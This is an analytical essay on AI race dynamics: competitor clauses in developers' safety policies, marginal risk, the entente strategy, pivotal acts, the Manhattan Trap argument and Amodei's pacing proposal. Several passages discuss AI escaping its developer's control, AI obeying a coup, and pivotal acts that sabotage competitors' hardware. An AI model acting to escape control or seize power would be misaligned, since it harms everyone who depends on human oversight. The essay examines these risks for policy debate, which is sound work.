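In Meta's February 2025 framework, the danger threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model had not crossed the threshold.

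### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier safety policies made stronger commitments. According to PC Gamer, the original 2023 policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on whether other developers did the same.

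Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan, which it could carry out in full without meeting that recommendation, is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and test its models' behaviour.

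The company attributes its decision to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision.

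Anthropic also admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because of what competitors might do. OpenAI, by contrast, can lower its safeguards only after confirming what a competitor has done. Preparing early is sensible, but Anthropic could have kept the promise and added an exception for the situation it feared.

Anthropic's models were also approaching the old thresholds. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the most immediate dangers of misalignment, but not necessarily to pause. Still, the policy was about to become more demanding, so it is natural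 to suspect that this affected the timing.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word, and he reports that some critics now consider all safety commitments by AI companies worthless.

Anthropic's defenders answer that it could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Critics reply that the promise read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant it to be conditional, it could have said so plainly. The defenders are right about what the policy said, but most readers misunderstood the promise for over two years, and Anthropic gained trust that the policy's actual terms didn't justify.

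The new policy does improve disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also disclose when it thinks a model poses a significant danger, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. These requirements make it easier for outsiders to see that Anthropic is taking a risk, but don't prevent it from doing so.

### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's Charter

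Google has also withdrawn a promise while citing competition. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then published principles that listed things it would not build, including AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

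This pledge covered how customers use AI and did little to slow Google's research, so competition over AI leadership is a poor reason to drop it. A better argument would be that the American military needs the best models and Google's might be the best. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so Google's refusal probably did more to lose Google contracts than to weaken the American military.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a very different promise: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

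OpenAI's Charter would have it stop competing with a careful rival, whereas the competitor clauses let a developer be less careful when a rival is careless. In the models discussed earlier, the Charter's commitment makes losing to a safe rival less bad, which reduces the reason to cut corners. But it doesn't help against a careless rival, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a project qualifies.

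The promise has had no visible effect. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic, an obvious candidate for a safety-conscious project, at least by its own account. But OpenAI kept competing and has not publicly declared that any project meets the condition. It could argue that Anthropic isn't careful enough or that AGI isn't close enough, and the Charter's wording is too vague to rule out either argument.

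Altman and Brockman now describe competition more favourably. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they write that it "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, and they propose shared safety standards. Supporting shared standards does not rule out stepping aside for a safer rival, but it is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound to do so.

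### Marginal risk

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all justify their clauses with the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to the danger that already exists. Suppose one developer has published a powerful model with no safeguards, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will use it for a catastrophic attack this year. If a second developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards, the chance might rise only to 10.5 percent, provided that nearly everyone who would misuse the second model could use the first instead. Safeguards on the second model would then prevent half a percentage point of risk, but they might prevent nearly ten percentage points if the first model did not exist.

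This reasoning is sound when the models are substitutes. It is strongest when the first model has open weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. If the first model is available only through its developer's website, the developer can still fix its safeguards, and a second careless release makes that fix less useful.

The company with the most capable model can seldom justify weaker safeguards by citing a competitor's equally dangerous model, because no competitor has one yet. Chinese models trail by months, so a leading American developer usually can't cite one when it launches its own. It might cite a Chinese model that it expects soon, but attackers can't use that model yet.

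The defence also fails for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping its developer's control and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 9.75 percent. The second model is just as dangerous as it would have been alone. Google's framework partly reflects this difference, because it compares Google's safeguards with those on other public models when the danger is misuse but doesn't mention this comparison for models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers models that can improve themselves, and Anthropic's covers every catastrophic risk. If OpenAI applied its first condition honestly, it could rarely use the clause for self-improving models, because lowering the safeguards would raise the overall risk.

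### Two developers that cite each other

Two developers that both use the defence can end up much less safe, even if it is correct for each decision. Suppose A's safeguards let through 1 percent of dangerous requests and B's let through 2 percent. Their models are equally capable and receive the same number of such requests, so the sum of the two percentages, 3, measures the danger to the world. Each company allows itself to loosen its safeguards if this raises the sum by no more than a tenth, which it considers too little to matter.

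1. A points to B's weaker safeguards and starts letting through 1.3 percent. The total rises to 3.3.
2. B points out that A has become less strict and goes to 2.33 percent. The total is now 3.63.
3. A measures its next change against this new total and goes to 1.66 percent, which brings the total to about 4.

After ten such steps, the total is 7.8, or 2.6 times its starting value. Neither company considered any of its own changes meaningful, because each judged its decision against the danger the other had just created.

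OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival would prevent most of this. If both companies had to follow it, A could loosen its safeguards until they let through just under 2 percent. B could not loosen its own, because it started out worse, so the total would stay below 4. Only one company can use such a clause at a time, because two companies can't each be safer than the other.

But the requirement depends on accurate measurement. Suppose each company believes that its own safeguards let through a fifth less than they really do. A will then think it is still safer than B when it lets through almost 2.5 percent. B can go to about 3.1 by the same reasoning, A to 3.9, and so on without limit. Such mistakes are easy to make, since one company may be better at blocking questions about pathogens and the other at stopping hackers. The requirement also protects little against a rival with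 no policy. If B removes all its safeguards, the requirement lets A remove nearly all of its own.

Google's security rule lets a company match its rivals without being better than any of them. If every developer did this, security could fall everywhere to the level of the least protected comparable model. If every developer adopted Anthropic's clause, this decline would not happen, but each could wait for the others to show strong safety measures first, which is the assurance problem from the earlier worked example.

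The slide is still mostly hypothetical. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it has apparently never done so.

### What an unconditional promise would do

Anthropic replies to its critics that an unconditional promise might only remove the careful developer from the competition. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody else did, its competitors would have the most capable models, and it might lose the customers, researchers and political influence that let it promote safety. Gan's model gives this argument some support, because when one company in the model slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

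The reply is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A developer that stops training larger models can still sell its existing ones and use them for safety research. Amodei also accepts that Anthropic doesn't have to lead to set an example. An unconditional promise may influence competitors in ways that a conditional one can't. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. But a rival has less reason to slow down if it can release Anthropic from its commitment by speeding up.

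However, a strict promise can give a company a reason to decide that no model has crossed the threshold. The tests are rarely clear enough to prevent this, as Anthropic's remarks about Opus 4.6 suggest. A company that openly admits it is taking a risk may be better than one that keeps its promise by interpreting the evidence in its own favor.

Some form of competitor clause is therefore defensible, and a few features would limit its harm. One is to measure danger against what was available at a fixed date. For known biological threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. With a fixed baseline, a competitor's careless release can't make the next model look harmless by comparison.

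A good clause would also:

- apply only to misuse, where one model can substitute for another
- require a confirmed release by a competitor, not a prediction of one
- require the developer to stay safer than that competitor, with an outside body making the comparison
- need the approval of people who don't run the company, as Anthropic's does when the comparison plays a major role
- expire unless the developer renews it, because OpenAI's clause does not say what happens if the rival later improves its safeguards.

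None of this would stop a developer from rewriting its policy. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause and Google deleted its weapons pledge without needing a competitor clause. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, saying that it needed society-wide solutions and did not meet the new criteria. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-4o, which reportedly exceeded its internal standard for persuasion. A rule that a developer can't change by itself has to come from outside. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, where it writes that third parties should probably govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

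## The argument that winning the race means dominating everyone else

A developer or country that won the race to AGI would be a problem for everyone else even if it had run every test and kept control of its AI. If AGI is as powerful as the people who want to win usually claim, the winner would have power over the rest of the world. Some critics therefore describe racing to AGI as an attempt at world domination, whatever the racers say they want. The usual reply is that somebody will have this power, so it should be a democracy.

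### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei gave the best-known version of this reply in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay that Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei calls it the "entente" strategy, and it works like this:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It secures its supply chain, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
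2. The coalition uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology during the Cold War.
4. The coalition's worst adversaries end up isolated. They find it better to stop competing and take the benefits than to "fight a superior foe".

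The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that an authoritarian country must not be the first to build powerful AI. He imagines an AI equivalent to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If one country's military controlled it and no other country had anything similar, the others would be "outsmarted at every turn", like mice at war with humans. Dictators today also need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI could do the work without them. Amodei thinks only comparable AI could protect a country against these threats. He also fears that recursive self-improvement might let whoever is ahead increase their lead.

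Aschenbrenner's version puts more weight on safety. He thinks the most dangerous period will come when AI is rapidly improving itself, and that a country with a rival two months behind would rush through it. A country two years ahead could instead "cash in" part of its lead (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), for instance by stopping for six months to work on alignment. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the technology's spread. He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable because each side would be too tempted to break out of it.

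Both men base their arguments on dangers that many of their critics also take seriously. Unlike most politicians who talk about beating China, they say what the winner should do with its lead.

### From winning to overriding everyone else

A critic can accept nearly all of this and still object:

1. People who urge a race say that the first AGI will give its owner the power to override everyone else.
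2. A developer or state that races for this reason wants to be that owner.
3. It is therefore seeking the power to override everyone else.
4. This is true whatever it intends to do with the power, because everyone else will depend on its goodwill.

Someone who favors racing can deny that winning means dominating everyone else by arguing that AGI would not give anyone that much power. But in that case, coming second would not be a catastrophe, and there would be less reason to hurry.

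Amodei's comparison with mice applies as much to India or Brazil facing an American AI as to America facing a Chinese one, so the winner's intentions may not reassure anyone.

There are cases in between, though. AGI might bring an advantage that is very large but not decisive, such as the decade of faster growth in many of Sytsma's simulations, and a government could reasonably hurry a little to avoid falling that far behind. Another government might think there is only a 10 percent chance that AGI will be decisive, and race as a precaution. Neither wants to rule the world, but the smaller stakes or lower odds also give each a weaker reason to cut corners on safety. And if AGI does prove decisive and the second government wins the race, every other country will be in the position that government feared.

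The charge is therefore most damaging to people who argue for haste by saying that the winner will take everything, but describe ordinary competition when asked what they want to win.

### Pivotal acts

Some people who worry about AI safety want the winner to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action, taken with powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch lists several forms this could take in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The winner might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with campaigns to shut competitors down by legal means, or threaten them until they stop.

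Critch had heard the same reasoning from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the hardware that other projects need.

Critch agrees about the danger but rejects the conclusion, because the first group doesn't have to do everything itself. It will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI, and it can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

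He also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A company with this plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with them. As the company grows, its employees begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once they have powerful technology, they feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them. People who leave the company tell other developers about the plan, and those developers race harder and take more risks because they fear for their property and even their physical safety.

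The models discussed earlier support him here. If a rival intends to disable a developer, coming second is worth very little even when the rival's AI is safe, so the developer has more reason to weaken its safety measures.

Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers planning to do it themselves. One commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they doubt that anyone can persuade governments in time. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed reaching the same result through many steps by many institutions. A commenter on the follow-up suggested that perhaps nobody in the debate could yet name a strategy that was both effective and politically acceptable.

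Events in 2026 give Critch some support. Mythos Preview fell short of AGI, yet it alarmed officials enough that they started work on an executive order. But the scheme the order created is voluntary and could not stop an unsafe AGI project.

Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. The entente strategy is not a pivotal act, since a coalition would carry it out over years and try to win other countries' consent. But its last stage resembles one of the methods Critch lists, which is to demonstrate an overwhelming threat and then bargain with competitors to get them to give up.

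### "AGI dictatorship" at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders worried about one another in a similar way. Musk's cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said he had been "concerned that Demis [Hassabis] could create an AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, as Transformer reports in *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. By the summer of 2017 they wanted to make OpenAI a for-profit company because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing power.

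That July, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI had to do to build safe AGI. OpenAI published the message in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024). One item was to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. With enough money, he wrote, they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born." Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman agreed completely and replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and eventually a "government project", for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date.

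The founders then fell out over who would be in charge. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. In September Sutskever told Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", as Futurism reports in *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*. OpenAI rejected Musk's terms, and he left the following February. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive.

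OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection probably makes him look worse. But Sutskever wrote the message about dictatorship seven years earlier, to the people he was negotiating with, and there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. Sutskever objected to the power the structure would give Musk, and critics of racing now judge every developer by the power it would gain. Musk had helped found OpenAI to prevent DeepMind from dominating the world, and within two years his partners feared that he might dominate it himself.

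None of this shows that OpenAI planned to dominate anyone. Its founders thought AGI could make somebody a dictator, and they turned down an arrangement that might have done so. They still wanted to be far ahead of everyone else in hardware.

Amodei also accepts that AI companies might misuse AI to seize power. In order of severity, he worries about the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries other than China with large data centres, and AI companies. He calls it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies, given his job. They control data centres and the best models, know the most about using those models, and may be in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

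He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products for propaganda. Such promises would be useful, but developers have already rewritten several of their safety promises when competition made them inconvenient.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against racing using only the assumptions behind the case for it. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They argue that a race would then lead to three dangers, and that a country would have to overcome all three to win anything worth having.

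The first danger is war, because China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project that could disarm them, much as MAIM predicts. The United States could avoid a serious risk of this in only three ways:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
- The project might stay secret. But the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see.
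- China might expect to win. But it would expect this only in a very close race, where nobody has the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

Better security at the American project wouldn't solve this. If Chinese spies can get in, China keeps pace, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

Racing for a decisive advantage also raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Such an advantage probably requires AI that improves extremely fast, because slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But the faster the AI improves, the less time researchers have to develop ways to control it. Losing control would also do more damage if the AI were powerful enough to defeat every army.

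Even if the country avoids war and keeps control of its AI, someone could use the AI to seize power at home. Whoever controls an AI that can defeat China's army can probably defeat their own country's institutions too. That could be one company, the head of the project or part of the security services. Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, but an AI might obey. A race would also require the country to build the AI quickly and in secret, so the public would have little say in who controlled it. Amodei has a similar fear about how few "fingers on the button" there might be, since a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

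Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and should prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each, the threshold would be 50 percent. The conclusion depends on how bad a race would be, and the three dangers are meant to show that it would be very bad.

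The argument about war leaves out the possibility that China is unaware of superintelligence now but may become aware of it later. An American official might want to race before then, and the public evidence that Beijing isn't racing makes this more tempting. But a large American project, with politicians boasting about it, is one of the things most likely to alert China.

### War and loss of control without a decisive advantage

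Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less confident that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Their paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, covers the risks of losing the race, war, and loss of control. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless activity in the other's data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

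Other routes to war don't require anyone to gain a decisive advantage. A race could push countries to automate more of their military decisions, perhaps including nuclear launches, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two countries might go to war because each believes it would probably win. A racer would still face these risks if it stopped believing that the winner will take everything.

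Rendall and his coauthors also argue that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several assumptions. The United States would have to reach superintelligence before China attacked. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of this in an administration that has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance". This is perhaps a little harsh, since a later presidential memo requires the AI used in national security to be controllable. But that requirement applies to what the military buys and doesn't commit anyone to pause for six months during a race.

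Their paper mentions concentrated power only briefly. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and they reply that an American monopoly could produce a dictator in America.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark objects to the entente strategy for nearly the opposite reason, because he thinks the winner wouldn't dominate anyone. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He believes that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West tries to scale up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners.

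He supports this by arguing that most alignment work trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, and that companies spend far less on control than on capabilities. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He says a company with a good plan would have no reason to hide it, because even the loser of the race would prefer that the winner keep control of its AGI.

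Alignment research has advanced since Tegmark wrote this in 2024, but his main point has held up well. In September 2026, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

The charge of domination and the objection about losing control are best understood as alternatives, since nobody can rule the world with an AI they don't control. A racer gains too much power if it keeps control of its AI. If it loses control, it gains no power and may ruin everybody else.

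A commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed out that he and Amodei disagree about which risk is more likely. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is much more likely than loss of control will find the entente strategy more attractive than someone who thinks the reverse. This is true, but even a strong fear of dictatorship is a reason to build AGI only if the builder can control it.

Tegmark proposes instead that every country allow "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Countries already set safety standards for drugs and aircraft out of self-interest, and could do the same for AI without a treaty. Developers would have to show with numbers that a product was safe, as jet engine makers must, and AGI would not be allowed until someone could do this for it.

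The proposal's advantage is that a government would ban uncontrollable AI in its own interest, even if it didn't trust China. But Tegmark defines tool AI by whether people can control it, so regulators would have to decide what counts as control, which is the hardest question. A government that believed it could control AGI would still be tempted to build it.

### Deterrence, shared benefits and side effects

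Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that they want to deter China, not dominate it. Countries often seek strong weapons without wanting to rule anyone. But the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades during the Cold War without either having a decisive advantage. If AGI works the same way, a close second is enough for deterrence. If instead only the first country gains such an advantage, it will have removed everyone else's ability to resist, even if it never threatens anybody.

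Amodei also wants more than deterrence. He writes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and that a coalition dominant in AI could contain autocracies and limit how they use AI against their own people. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." These aims may be good, but the governments they target would not consider them defensive.

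He does argue that democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and should be very cautious with autonomous weapons. He adds that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee such tools. These limits are a serious answer to the fear of dictatorship in America, but they give the rest of the world less protection, since foreigners can't vote for those branches.

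The offer to share AI's benefits has a similar weakness, because a country could receive every benefit and still have no way to refuse the coalition's terms. Sharing medicines and cheap energy would still make a dominant coalition much easier to live with, and it would reduce the reason to cut corners by making second place less bad. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference goes further because it limits what the winner may do, but it would have to bind every later American government too. If each four-year presidential term carried a 2 percent chance of a leader who would abuse this power, the chance of getting at least one such leader within a century would be about 40 percent. Giving other countries some control over the AI itself would be a better answer, but the winner would have to give up part of its superiority.

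A more philosophical reply is that people don't plan everything they foresee. Someone who drives to work knows that the car will pollute the air but doesn't plan to pollute. A developer could likewise build AGI to cure diseases or make money and merely foresee that it would become very powerful.

One way to test whether a racer intends to dominate others is to ask whether its project would fail if AGI didn't bring that power. If AGI gave no military advantage, OpenAI could still sell it and scientists could still use it to find cures. For a company that mainly wants these things, dominance is at most a side effect, though the company should still answer for a side effect this large. The entente strategy would fail without a military advantage, because the coalition needs superior force to make its adversaries give up. People intend the means they choose, so those who choose this strategy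 intend that superiority.

### If somebody will dominate anyway

The best reply accepts that winning the race means dominating everyone else, but argues that if somebody is going to gain decisive power, it matters a great deal who it is. A flawed democracy would probably treat the world better than the Chinese Communist Party. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable if the country stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would.

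They also give an example in which racing looks rational. A government believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds. But the example leaves out the other two dangers. If racing also brings a risk of an equally disastrous war, which holding back would avoid, the total risk from racing passes 20 percent once the chance of war is above about 11 percent. Any chance of a dictator at home lowers that threshold further.

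If the government thought China was 80 percent likely to build superintelligence, racing would look much better again. The reply is therefore only as strong as the evidence that a worse winner is likely and that racing makes that outcome less likely. The public evidence about Beijing doesn't support a probability anywhere near 80 percent today, and an American race could raise it.

Any competitor can also make the same reply. Tegmark has described a camp in the AI safety community whose members say superintelligence is inevitable, so it's better for their own company or group to build it. Altman and Musk said much the same about Google, and Anthropic says it about less careful developers. A Chinese official could say it about the United States, and if they all act on it, they create the race that each of them calls inevitable.

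### Who has actually described a plan

The entente strategy is a plan for dominance because it aims for a military position so strong that adversaries stop competing, and it proposes steps towards that goal, including scaling up quickly and withholding chips. Both supporters and critics have understood it this way. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* praises Amodei's essay and says that AI might secure "the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". Current Affairs attacks his view that "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)".

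But Amodei's plan is for a coalition of governments, so "unilateral" is the wrong word for it. It wouldn't have Anthropic rule anyone, and the company can't carry out the military part by itself. Amodei has also since asked the whole industry to slow down, which is hard to combine with scaling quickly. Aschenbrenner's plan is closer to unilateral dominance, since the United States would win first and negotiate afterwards, but he is an investor and has no power to carry it out.

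Official statements are vaguer. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The program is meant to win the race, and its name recalls a project that built a weapon, but the recommendation as Rendall and colleagues quote it doesn't specify what the United States should do with AGI. The AI Action Plan's talk of global dominance is weaker evidence of a plan to dominate other countries than it seems. David Sacks explained victory as the world running on American technology, which is closer to market share than to conquest. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government trying to gain decisive power over China would be unlikely to do.

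Most company statements don't support the charge either. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which describes only a wish to be ahead. Anthropic's 2023 prediction that the leading companies would be too far ahead to catch was a sales pitch about market competition. OpenAI's founders refused Musk's request for unilateral control, though this shows only that they opposed giving it to him.

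Tegmark reports that some people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". If officials or executives talk like this, their words would be the best evidence for this argument, but he doesn't name them, and he opposes the strategy.

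## Whether developers can slow down together

Mutual restraint is the main alternative to racing for dominance, and in September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers said they wanted it. The three months since have tested whether they can slow down while competing with one another and with China.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposes "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Amodei thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Current models misbehave in more instructive ways, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger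 if researchers use the time well.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
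3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step took effect immediately, and it bound only Anthropic. Amodei asked governments to require it of other developers. The second step depends on cooperation from his competitors, and the third on cooperation from the Chinese government.

Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of authoritarian states, chiefly China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If American developers slowed down by more than their lead, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

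This condition is hard to reconcile with Amodei's goal of gaining an extra year or two. The American lead is probably between three and nine months, so democracies acting alone would use it up before they gained that time. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. But these measures give China less reason to cooperate on the third step.

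### What Altman and Musk agreed to

An hour after the essay appeared, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Altman agreed soon afterwards that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was the main dissenter among the well-known chief executives, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

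Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A few weeks later, OpenAI shelved a version of Astra that had failed its safety tests. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Amodei's essay, since OpenAI had already slowed its work on Astra in August.

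Musk's endorsement committed him to nothing, and his company doesn't seem to have announced any comparable measures.

That Saturday night David Sacks, the former White House adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. This was a reasonable test of the companies' sincerity, whatever his motives.

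### Washington's objection

Trump and House Speaker Johnson both rejected a slowdown because of China. Congress was divided and had done little to regulate AI, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Days before that essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

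Amodei's plan allows for this objection, since it would slow American developers only as far as their lead over China permits. Officials could still reply that nobody knows the lead precisely enough to use up most of it safely. If Washington assumed a nine-month lead and the true lead was three months, it could accidentally put China ahead. That would be a reason to start with a short delay, which is roughly what Anthropic later did.

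The administration has since shifted its position slightly. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, which is much weaker than requiring them.

### Beijing's objection

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Next Web summarized this in its headline as an accusation that he was following a Cold War script. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as fearmongering.

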